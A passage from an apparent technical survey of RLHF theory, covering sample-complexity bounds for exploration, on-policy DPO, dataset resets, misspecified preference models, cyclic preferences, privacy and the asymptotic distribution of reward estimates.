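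*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm called SE-POPO. The work is motivated by a weakness in drawing the second response from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Once the main policy is much better than the reference, it wins nearly every comparison, and the labels no longer show which of its responses are best.

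SE-POPO keeps the second policy, called the sampler, fixed for an interval of many rounds. In each round it fits a reward by maximum likelihood plus a bonus for rewards whose optimal policy would beat the sampler often. Because the bonus and the regret are both in units of win probability, the regret bound for an interval contains no $1/\gamma$. To convert it to reward, let $y^\star$ be the best response, $y$ the policy's response and $y'$ the sampler's, and let $R\ge1$ be the reward range. If $y$ is at most one unit better than $y'$, then

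$$r^\star(x,y^\star)-r^\star(x,y)\;\le\;20R\,\big[P(y^\star\text{ beats }y')-P(y\text{ beats }y')\big].$$

The factor is linear in $R$, but the condition requires a good sampler. SE-POPO obtains one by using each interval's final policy as the sampler for the next. Suppose the sampler's response has a reward 10 units below that of the best response, which beats it 99.995% of the time. Any response whose win rate against the sampler's is within 0.1 of that must be at least 2.2 units better than the sampler's. Each interval therefore improves the sampler's reward by a roughly constant amount, and after about $R$ intervals the sampler is close to the best response, where comparisons are informative again.

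For a vanishing KL penalty, the theorem bounds the suboptimality gap by $\varepsilon$ after

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

comparisons, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards. Chen and colleagues present it as the first bound for online RLHF that is polynomial in the reward range, answering an open question. A seventh power is still large. Ignoring all other factors, $R^7$ is smaller than the $1/\gamma^2$ in Xiong and colleagues' bound only for $R$ of about 7 or more, and smaller than the $1/\gamma$ that APO needs only from about 22.

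The theorem also doesn't directly refute Das and colleagues, because the two results define $d$ differently. APO assumes rewards that are linear in $d$ features, while SE-POPO assumes win probabilities that are linear in $d$ features of a pair. A linear reward passed through a sigmoid does not generally satisfy the second assumption with the same $d$. Chen and colleagues extend their result to other models through a general complexity measure, but standard bounds on such measures for sigmoid models grow with the ratio of the sigmoid's largest slope to its smallest, so the exponential dependence could reappear for those models. Direct comparisons remove that dependence for a finite list of responses, but it is unclear from these two theorems whether a learner can also keep APO's dependence on the reward dimension.

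Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the annotator. They compared SE-POPO with DPO repeated on fresh samples and with XPO, which adds a reward-based exploration bonus to DPO.

| Measure after three rounds | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate on held-out prompts, same annotator | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
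| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, same annotator | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO scores highest in every evaluation, but its lead over iterative DPO is about one point or less when the same annotator is used in training and testing. Its advantage is clearest on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge, but Chen and colleagues say that such benchmarks provide little information about how well an RLHF algorithm works. The experiments also omitted half of the exploration bonus to save computation.

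An ablation tests the main idea more directly. With iterative DPO, drawing both responses from the current policy raised the average reward from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third rounds. Drawing one of them from the initial policy raised it only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The printed table has the two third-round values the other way round, which contradicts the text and the main results.)

### When ordinary on-policy sampling is enough

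Iterative DPO has no exploration bonus, yet it performs nearly as well as the methods that have one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (January 2026) offers the explanation that a better policy produces more informative pairs, which lead to a better policy in the next round. In each round, the algorithm draws pairs from its current policy, collects labels and runs DPO on the new batch, always with the original $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the loss.

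The analysis uses log-linear policies $\pi_\omega\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\omega^\top\phi)$, with $\omega^\star=\theta^\star/\beta$ for the optimal regularised policy and weights of length at most $W$. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy whose weights are within $r$ of $\omega^\star$. It is at most $e^{2r}$ and falls to 1 as $r$ goes to zero. If the current error is $r_k$ and each batch has $m$ comparisons, the next error satisfies

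$$r_{k+1}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{d\,e^{4\beta W}}{\lambda\,\beta^2\,m}\;C(r_k)$$

up to logarithms, where $\lambda$ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance under the optimal policy.

For example, suppose $C(r)=e^{2r}$ and write $s$ for the square root of the fraction, so that $r_{k+1}=s\,e^{r_k}$. With $s=0.03$ and an initial error bound of 4, four rounds bring the bound to 1.64, 0.15, 0.035 and 0.031. Four batches of the same size drawn from the initial policy would give a bound of 0.82. With $s=0.08$, the bound rises to 4.4 after the first update, so the argument shows no improvement. The batch size therefore has to exceed a threshold proportional to $C(W)$. Above that threshold, the error bound shrinks exponentially in the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by $m$.

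For bounded rewards ($\beta W$ of order 1), and leaving out the dimension, reaching an error $\varepsilon$ in the weights takes on the order of

$$\frac{C(W)}{\varepsilon^2}\;\text{ offline}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max\left\{\frac{W^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(W)\log\frac W\varepsilon\right\}\;\text{ on-policy.}$$

The offline figure is a lower bound for every method that samples only from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With $C(W)=10{,}000$, $W=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is 100 million, compared with about one million on-policy. The squared error also bounds $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta)$, so $\beta$ times the squared error bounds the regularised gap. That gap falls as $1/(\beta m)$, the same fast rate as before, without a coverage factor once training has passed the threshold.

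The conditions are hard to meet when $\beta$ is small. $C(W)$ can be exponential in $W$, which is of order $1/\beta$, so the first batch may have to be very large. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is at most about $1/d$ and gets much smaller if the optimal policy gives nearly all its probability to one response. If rewards have a wide range, the factor $e^{4\beta W}$ reintroduces an exponential dependence on that range. On-policy sampling improves coverage of responses the model already produces occasionally, but it cannot find those it almost never produces.

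A variant avoids both $C(W)$ and $\lambda$ by drawing half of each batch from a precomputed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen to keep the largest uncertainty low. It converges in two rounds with on the order of $dW^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $\varepsilon$ now measures the error in the directions along which the optimal policy's responses vary. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm needs at least on the order of $d$ rounds, with a new second policy in each. But computing the variant's distribution requires optimising over all responses to every prompt, which is impossible for open-ended text.

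The experiments agree with the theory, but their design favours it. On summaries of Reddit posts, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off after one pass. On-policy DPO received new labels in every round, five times as many in total, so its advantage could come from better coverage or from more data. In a chat experiment with Llama 3, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%.

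### Restarting from existing responses

Online data can also be useful without new labels, which are expensive to collect. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) fit the reward model once to a fixed set of comparisons and change only where the policy starts writing during training. Ordinary PPO always starts from the prompt. Their algorithm, DR-PO, takes a response from a dataset, cuts it off at a random point and lets the policy finish it. The reward model scores the result, and a standard policy update with a KL penalty follows. Restarting partway through a response is easy with a language model because the developer only has to feed in the partial text.

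This lets the policy practise on good partial responses that it might seldom reach on its own. Let $C_1$ be the largest ratio between the probabilities that a comparison policy $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ give to a whole response, and $C_2\le C_1$ the same ratio for reaching a single step. For responses of $H$ steps with total reward at most $R$, $N$ continuations per update and $T$ updates, the gap $V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)$ is at most of order

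$$\frac{\sqrt{C_1}+\sqrt{C_3}}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}+HR\sqrt{\frac{C_2\log(T|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{H^{3/2}R\log C_2}{\sqrt T}+\beta H\log C_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of functions that estimate the long-run value of each token. Restarts help with the second term, the error in those value estimates, for which the data only need to cover $\pi$. The remaining two terms are the optimisation error and the cost of the KL penalty.

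Restarts do not help with $C_3$, which measures how well $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ covers every policy whose KL divergence from it is at most $TR/\beta$ at each step. Chang and colleagues call their assumption single-policy coverage and note that $C_3$ is finite. But with their recommended $T$ and $\beta$, the limit on the divergence is $108H^4R^3(\log C_2)^3/\varepsilon^3$. For 50 tokens, $R=1$, $\log C_2=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this limit is about $8\times10^{13}$, which excludes practically no policy. The number of labels needed is therefore polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ only if $C_3$ stays moderate over this set, and the theorem does not show that it does.

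The restarts worked well in practice. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DR-PO had a 70.2% win rate against human summaries with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 62.3% for PPO and 52.6% for DPO, averaged over three runs. DR-PO and PPO had almost the same KL divergence from the reference policy (16.8 and 16.3). Restarting in a quarter of cases gave a 61.7% win rate in a single run, compared with 60.7% without restarts and 68.5% when always restarting. The theorem assumes that the starting texts come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but the experiments used summaries written by people, so part of the improvement may come from the quality of those texts.

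## What happens when the assumptions fail

The guarantees so far assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the model class contains the true model and, in most cases, that training finds the exact optimum. When one of these assumptions fails, the bound gains an extra term. Some of these terms shrink as annotators label more data, but others leave a gap however large $n$ is, as poor coverage did in the problem where the plain MLE fails.

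### Labels that do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose there is one prompt, each response has its own weight, and annotators make three kinds of comparison equally often. They follow the Bradley-Terry model in 90% of comparisons and answer the other 10% at random. The random answers don't favour any response, but they can still cause the MLE to assign the highest reward to the wrong one.

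| Response | True reward | Compared with | Reward the MLE converges to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | response 4 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 3.2 | response 3 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 1.6 | responses 2 and 4 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | responses 1 and 3 | 0 |

Response 1 should beat response 4 in 98.2% of comparisons, but the random answers lower this to 93.4%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reduces the fitted reward difference from 4 to 2.65, or by 34%. The random answers reduce the two differences of 1.6 by only 14% each. The fitted reward of response 2 is the sum of these two smaller differences, so it is higher than that of response 1, and the greedy policy chooses response 2 and loses 0.8 in reward. The policy makes this error about 74% of the time with 3,000 comparisons and 98% of the time with 30,000.

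With unlimited data, the MLE converges to the reward $r_\infty$ whose predicted win probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs that annotators compare. The limit therefore depends on which pairs they compare. If annotators compared all six pairs equally often, the MLE would rank the responses by their total wins and put response 1 first.

Write $s=r_{\hat\theta}-r_\infty$ for the sampling error and $b=r_\infty-r^\star$ for the permanent error. The greedy policy then satisfies

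$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_x\big[s(x,\hat\pi(x))-s(x,\pi^\star(x))\big]+\mathbb E_x\big[b(x,\hat\pi(x))-b(x,\pi^\star(x))\big].$$

With good coverage, the part with $s$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$. The part with $b$ converges to 0.91 in the example, slightly above the true gap of 0.8. Pessimism doesn't help, because its confidence set shrinks around $r_\infty$. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the earlier calculation gives a floor of about $\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{Var}(b)]/(2\beta)$ in the regularised gap when $b$ is small compared with $\beta$. A developer who knew that 10% of the answers were random could correct for them and remove the floor. But the developer can't estimate that share from the labels in this example, because a Bradley-Terry model with no random answers fits the three win rates exactly.

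### A policy class that cannot express the reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can fail in a similar way even when every label follows the Bradley-Terry model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO with unlimited data picks the implicit reward closest to the true one, in the same weighted KL sense. If the policy class can't express the true reward, the reward DPO picks again depends on which pairs annotators compare.

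Gopalan and colleagues use the log-linear class from Shi and colleagues' three-response problem, with probabilities proportional to $e^a$, $e^{-a}$ and 1. DPO stayed at the reference policy in that problem. Gopalan and colleagues change the true rewards to 1, 2 and 0, and DPO can then do worse than that policy. The table gives the results at $\beta=1$ with unlimited data.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward |
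| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between 1 and 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Two-stage RLHF | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

Response 1 usually beats response 3, and this class can fit that preference only by making response 2 less likely. DPO starts to favour response 1 over response 2 once about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, if the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. The reference policy gives every response probability 1/3, so no policy can give a response more than three times its reference probability. DPO therefore fails here despite good coverage. This is consistent with the earlier guarantees for DPO under all-policy coverage, because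 they assume that the class contains the optimal policy.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. The offsets can change only in directions that leave the two-stage optimum unchanged to first order. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must therefore have equal offsets. An offset can then account for the reward of response 3, and AuxDPO reaches $a=-1/(2\beta)$ whichever pairs annotators compare. At $\beta=1$ its expected reward is 1.20, which is still below the two-stage figure. The theorem shows that the methods agree only when $\beta$ is large. A large $\beta$ keeps every policy close to the reference, so the guarantee covers only small improvements.

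In experiments, training Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The comparison did not include two-stage training, so the experiments don't show whether AuxDPO reaches its target policy.

### Doubly robust preference optimisation

A developer can correct for a preference model's errors instead of choosing a better model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from causal inference that combines two estimates of a policy's quality. Quality here is total preference, the probability that a response from the policy beats one from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This probability is well defined even if no reward function exists.

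Let $g(y,y')$ be the true probability that $y$ beats $y'$, leaving out the prompt, and $\hat g$ an estimate of it. Averaging $\hat g$ over responses from $\pi$ estimates the total preference but inherits every error in $\hat g$. One can also weight the observed wins by $\hat u=\pi/\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ estimates the policy that produced the data. This needs no preference model but inherits the errors in $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The doubly robust estimate averages

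$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\hat u(y_1)-\hat u(y_0)\big]\big[z-\hat g(y_1,y_0)\big]$$

over the dataset, where $z$ is 1 if $y_1$ won and 0 if it lost. The second part uses the observed errors of $\hat g$ to correct the first.

Let $h=\hat g-g$ be the error in $\hat g$, and let $\zeta$ be the relative error of the weights, so that $\hat u=(1+\zeta)\,\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With $y$ drawn from $\pi$ and $y'$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the first part is too high by $\mathbb E[h(y,y')]$ on average, and the correction has mean $-\mathbb E[(1+\zeta(y))\,h(y,y')]$. The remaining bias is $-\mathbb E[\zeta(y)\,h(y,y')]$, which is zero if either $\hat g$ or $\hat u$ is exact.

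Their algorithm, DRPO, maximises this estimate minus a KL penalty. Without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, they bound the difference in total preference between the best policy in the class and the learned one. When the model holds, they bound the suboptimality gap and compare this bound with those for PPO and DPO. Let $e_r$ be the root mean squared error of the fitted reward, $e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that of the ratio $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $v$ a measure of the complexity of the policy class. Up to constants and smaller terms, the bounds are as follows.

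| Method | Bound on the suboptimality gap |
| --- | --- |
| DRPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+e_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e_r$ |
| PPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+e_r$ |
| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta}+\sqrt{v/n}/\beta+e_{\mathrm{ref}}$ |

If both errors stay at 0.1 however much data there is, the floor is 0.01 for DRPO and 0.1 for the other two. If both fall like $n^{-1/4}$, their product falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so DRPO keeps the usual rate and the others do not. (The recommended $\beta$ for DPO appears upside down in the paper. It has to shrink like $1/\log n$ for the exponential term to vanish.)

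A developer who sampled the responses from a known model can set $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and remove the floor, even if the preference model is useless. The drawback is larger constants in the bound. The theorem assumes all-policy coverage, meaning that $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is bounded for every candidate policy, and large ratios make the correction very noisy. In practice, Xu, Ye and colleagues clip the ratios, which reintroduces some of the bias that the correction was meant to remove.

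In a test on film reviews, where the true preferences and reference policy were known, the estimator's error barely fell beyond 800 samples when both were replaced with bad estimates. With either one correct, the error was much lower, and with both correct it was close to zero at 1,500 samples. DRPO also did better than PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries with GPT-4o as the judge. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the version with a Bradley-Terry model beat PPO in 57% of comparisons and was about level with DPO. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes a related method, variance-reduced preference optimisation, which can be added to existing algorithms to make better use of data when the reward or preference model is wrong.

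### When preferences form a cycle

Some preferences don't fit any reward function. Suppose response A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Each response loses to another more often than not, so a reward function would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible. Without $r^\star$, $V(\pi)$ and the suboptimality gap are undefined.

One can still fit a Bradley-Terry model, but if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the MLE gives A the highest reward because A wins most often overall, even though it loses to C 70% of the time. Total preference has the same problem. Against a reference policy that chooses uniformly, A wins 57% of the time, C 53% and B 40%. With no KL penalty, DRPO would choose A and have no gap in total preference.

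An equilibrium policy from game theory can replace the best policy. Suppose two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response the annotator prefers wins. An equilibrium policy is one that no opponent beats more than half the time. In the example, it chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and wins exactly half the time against each of them.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, add KL penalties for both players. With $P(\pi,\pi')$ for the probability that $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ and the divergences averaged over prompts, the payoff is

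$$G_\beta(\pi,\pi')=P(\pi,\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

At equilibrium the payoff is 1/2, by symmetry. The game-theoretic gap of a learned policy is therefore

$$\tfrac12-\min_{\pi'}G_\beta(\hat\pi,\pi').$$

At $\beta=0$ this gap is how far the strongest opponent's win rate against $\hat\pi$ exceeds 50%. It is 0.2 for a policy that always chooses A, because C beats A 70% of the time. If a reward function does exist and $\hat\pi$ is worse than the best response by a small $\Delta$ on a prompt, the gap on that prompt is about $\Delta/4$, so a gap of 0.05 in the game is comparable to a suboptimality gap of about 0.2.

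Ye and colleagues fit a preference function by maximum likelihood and keep every function in the class $\mathcal P$ that makes similar predictions on the data. Their algorithm returns the policy with the best worst-case payoff over these functions and over all opponents. If $\mathcal P$ contains the true preference function, their 2024 theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\tfrac12-\min_{\pi'}G_\beta(\hat\pi,\pi')\;\le\;4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C_{\mathrm{game}}\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},$$

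where, with $\pi^\star$ now the equilibrium policy and $\hat P$ the fitted function,

$$C_{\mathrm{game}}=\max_{\pi'}\,\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\frac{\big(P(\pi^\star,\pi')-\hat P(\pi^\star,\pi')\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(P-\hat P)^2\big]} .$$

The bound has no factor of $1/\gamma$, because the gap is measured in win probability and is never converted back into reward. But the coverage requirement is stronger than for a single policy. The data must cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent, since any of them might beat it. If annotators never compared A with C, no one could learn from the data that A loses to C. The greedy-sampling theorem of 2025 improves the rate to $1/n$ at a fixed $\beta$, but its bound includes the factor $e^{8/\beta}$.

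Ye and colleagues themselves doubt that a fixed dataset can provide this coverage for language models. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models of different sizes, one of which would have supplied the data for the other. They therefore recommend collecting new comparisons during training.

They also trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same Llama 3 8B model and data. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the preference model was right 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%, while the two were close on the other parts. The preference model reads both responses together, which may make it easier to find the mistake in one of them, so its higher score doesn't show that human preferences contain cycles.

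### Biased ratings and biased comparisons

Annotators may also rank responses consistently but distort the differences between them. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considers whether this could explain why developers prefer comparisons to numerical ratings. In the paper's model, the average rating of a response is an increasing function of its true reward. One of the paper's examples is the square function, which gives a reward of 0.9 an average rating of 0.81 and a reward of 0.1 an average rating of 0.01.

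Such a bias preserves the order, so enough ratings still identify the best response, but they may do so slowly. Suppose the average ratings are accurate to within 0.01. A response with reward 0.1 is then indistinguishable from one with reward 0, and choosing wrongly loses 0.1. Reducing the rating error to a quarter only halves the possible loss. If every rating is equally noisy, the rating error falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so the worst-case gap falls only like $n^{-1/4}$. (In their example the noise also shrinks for poor responses, which makes the task easier.)

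When ratings are extremely biased and comparisons are unbiased, Ji, Wang and colleagues find that pessimistic MLE on the comparisons has a better guarantee than a pessimistic method on the ratings. If the comparisons are also biased, and bias and noise are equally strong in both kinds of feedback, comparisons no longer have a provable advantage. The choice therefore depends on which kind of feedback people give more accurately. Ji, Wang and colleagues suggest that comparisons succeed in practice because they are less biased, but this can't be tested with their theorems.

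Their analysis gives each prompt-response pair its own reward, which is why the bias only slows learning. With a linear reward model, the squared reward is usually not linear in the features, so the bias can leave some suboptimality that more comparisons don't remove. The bias also has this effect on the regularised gap. Suppose two responses have true rewards 1 and 0.5, the reference policy produces both equally often, and $\beta=0.5$. The optimal policy then chooses the better response with probability 0.73. Training on the squared rewards raises this to 0.82, which lowers the regularised value by 0.01 however many comparisons there are.

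Annotators' biases do more harm when they change the order of the answers. If annotators add 0.3 to the reward of any long answer, the learned policy will choose a long answer over a short one that is up to 0.3 better. Annotators who value different things also break the assumption of one shared reward. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Skalse and Abate on learning rewards from demonstrations, in which a model of choice similar to Bradley-Terry was robust to a fairly wide range of errors, while a model that assumed people always choose optimally was robust to none.

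### Finite prompts and imperfect optimisation

Even with the true reward, a developer trains on a finite set of prompts and stops after a finite number of steps. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study these errors alone by assuming that the learner observes true rewards. Here $n$ counts prompts, not comparisons. Let $V^S_\beta$ be the average regularised value over the training prompts and $\pi_S$ the policy that maximises it. The regularised gap satisfies

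$$V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\underbrace{|V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V^S_\beta(\pi_S)|}_{\text{concentration}}+\underbrace{|V^S_\beta(\pi_S)-V^S_\beta(\hat\pi)|}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{|V^S_\beta(\hat\pi)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)|}_{\text{generalisation}}.$$

The concentration error arises because the training prompts may be easier or harder than average. The optimisation error arises because training does not fully optimise its objective. The generalisation error is the difference between the policy's results on training prompts and on new ones. Li, Yi and colleagues bound the generalisation error by showing that replacing one training prompt changes the policy's value on any prompt only slightly.

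For linear rewards and a fixed $\beta$, the exact optimum on the training prompts has a regularised gap of at most order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. After $T$ steps, the bounds are of order

$$T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$$

for gradient ascent and for its stochastic version, which uses part of the data at each step. Both vanish if $n$ and $T$ grow together, but at a fixed $T$ the optimisation term is a floor. With constants set to 1 and 10,000 prompts, the optimisation term matches the other one only after $10^8$ steps of gradient ascent or $10^{16}$ stochastic steps. Training runs are far shorter, so the bound says little about how much they leave unfinished.

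The $1/\sqrt n$ rate is probably also too pessimistic. The policy with the true weights is the best one on every prompt, so a finite set of prompts doesn't bias the choice of weights. Li, Yi and colleagues prove that if the features vary enough, the true weights are the only optimum once the number of prompts exceeds a threshold roughly proportional to $d$. The regularised gap of the exact optimum is then zero, although the concentration and generalisation errors are still of order $1/\sqrt n$. These errors cancel in the gap itself, but the decomposition takes their absolute values, so the bound doesn't reflect the cancellation.

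When the features don't vary enough, the analysis instead assumes that the features of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. A prompt can then have at most $d$ responses, which excludes open-ended text.

### Privacy

Comparison data can contain sensitive prompts, and a developer may want to guarantee that the trained model reveals little about any one of them. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}}$, apart from a tiny allowance, so a smaller $\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}$ means more privacy. The method in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* protects the whole record, including the prompt and both responses. It adds noise to the gradients while fitting the reward model, then derives the policy from that model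 without using the data again.

For linear rewards and all-policy coverage, the March 2026 theorem bounds the regularised gap by order

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac dn+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}^2}\right),$$

up to logarithms. The privacy term is the larger one when $n$ is below $1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}^2$, which is 100 comparisons at $\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}=0.1$ and 10,000 at $\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}=0.01$. It shrinks faster than the sampling error, so it leaves no floor.

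The paper also proves a minimax lower bound for all private methods. For a fixed $\beta$ and $n$ above a multiple of $d$, it has order

$$\max\left\{\frac dn,\;\min\left(\frac{1}{n\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}},\,\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}^2}\right)\right\}.$$

The two bounds match once $n$ exceeds about $d/\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}$. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}=0.01$, the bounds show that privacy determines the best possible rate between about 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. With $d=4{,}096$ and the same $\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}$, there is no such range, since $d/\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}$ is about 410,000.

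These thresholds understate the error that privacy adds in high dimensions. The upper bound treats the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance as a constant, but for features of bounded length this eigenvalue is at most of order $1/d$. The standard guarantee for noisy gradients divides by it, which raises the privacy term to at least order $d^2/(n^2\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}^2)$. The privacy term then dominates up to about $d/\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}^2$ comparisons, or 410,000 for $d=4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}=0.1$.

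In simulations with seven features, 1,000 comparisons, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm p}=1$ and $\beta=2$, the method had a regularised gap of 0.024, compared with 0.270 for a private version of DPO. With $\beta=0.5$ and only 100 comparisons, the method did worse, with a gap of 0.323 compared with 0.176 for private DPO. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, which lets the policy exploit the noise in the private reward. For language models, the method replaces the exact regularised policy with best-of-N sampling, which the theorem doesn't cover.

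### Features that change during training

Most of these theorems assume that the features are fixed, but Liu and colleagues note that developers often train the whole reward model. The privacy paper defends the assumption on the grounds that many developers freeze a pretrained model and train only a small layer on top.

Freezing the features keeps the theorems applicable, but the true reward may depend on something the features omit, which can leave an error that more data won't remove. Poor coverage makes this error larger. Suppose the compared responses differ by 0.1 along some feature, and an omitted property always adds 0.05 to the reward difference. The fitted weight on that feature is then about 0.5 too high, so the predicted difference for a response one unit away along it is wrong by about 0.5, even though the model fits the compared pairs.

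Training every parameter can lower this floor, but it changes what $d$ and $\Sigma$ mean. A reward model with a billion parameters trained on 100,000 comparisons has $\sqrt{d/n}=100$, so a bound that sets $d$ to the number of parameters guarantees nothing. The bounds for general reward classes replace $d$ with the logarithm of a covering or bracketing number, but for a neural network that logarithm usually grows with the number of parameters too. The data covariance $\Sigma$ depends on the features the model has at the end of training, so a developer can't calculate coverage beforehand.

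If training moves the parameters only slightly, the reward is approximately linear in them. The features are then the gradients of the reward at the starting point, and they stay fixed. This gives $d$ in the billions, but most of those directions may hardly vary in the data. For a suitably regularised estimate, an effective dimension can often take the place of $d$:

$$d_\lambda=\sum_k\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\lambda},$$

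where $\mu_k$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. If $\mu_k=1/k^2$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, this is about 157 however many parameters there are. Applying such a bound to a real reward model would require measuring how fast its eigenvalues fall and checking that training stays close enough to the starting point for the linear approximation to hold.

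## The asymptotic distribution of the reward parameters

Developers can use the limiting distribution of the MLE to put a confidence interval around a fitted reward, as long as the data meet conditions that real preference data often violate.

### Fisher information

Take one comparison with feature difference $u=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_0)$ and a label $z$ that is 1 if $y_1$ wins and 0 if it loses. The slope of its log-likelihood is $(z-\sigma(\theta^\top u))\,u$. At the true weights this slope is zero on average, and its covariance is the Fisher information:

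$$I(\theta^\star)=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(\theta^{\star\top}u)\,uu^\top\big],\qquad \sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)\,(1-\sigma(t)).$$

A comparison is most informative when the two responses have very different features but similar rewards, since $\sigma'$ is largest at zero. *PILAF* (2025), which designs a sampling scheme for reward modelling, makes the same point about responses of similar quality. The data covariance $\Sigma$ is the same average without the factor $\sigma'$, so for large $n$ the information lies between $\gamma\Sigma$ and $\Sigma/4$. The asymptotic distribution depends on the actual values of $\sigma'$ rather than the worst-case value $\gamma$.

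The proof that $\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)$ tends to $\mathcal N\big(0,I(\theta^\star)^{-1}\big)$ has three steps:

1. As $n$ grows, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value. If the information is invertible, the expected value has a single peak at $\theta^\star$, so $\hat\theta$ converges to $\theta^\star$.
2. Let $g_n$ be the slope of the average log-likelihood at $\theta^\star$. It is a mean of $n$ independent terms with mean zero and covariance $I$, so by the central limit theorem $\sqrt n\,g_n$ tends to $\mathcal N(0,I)$.
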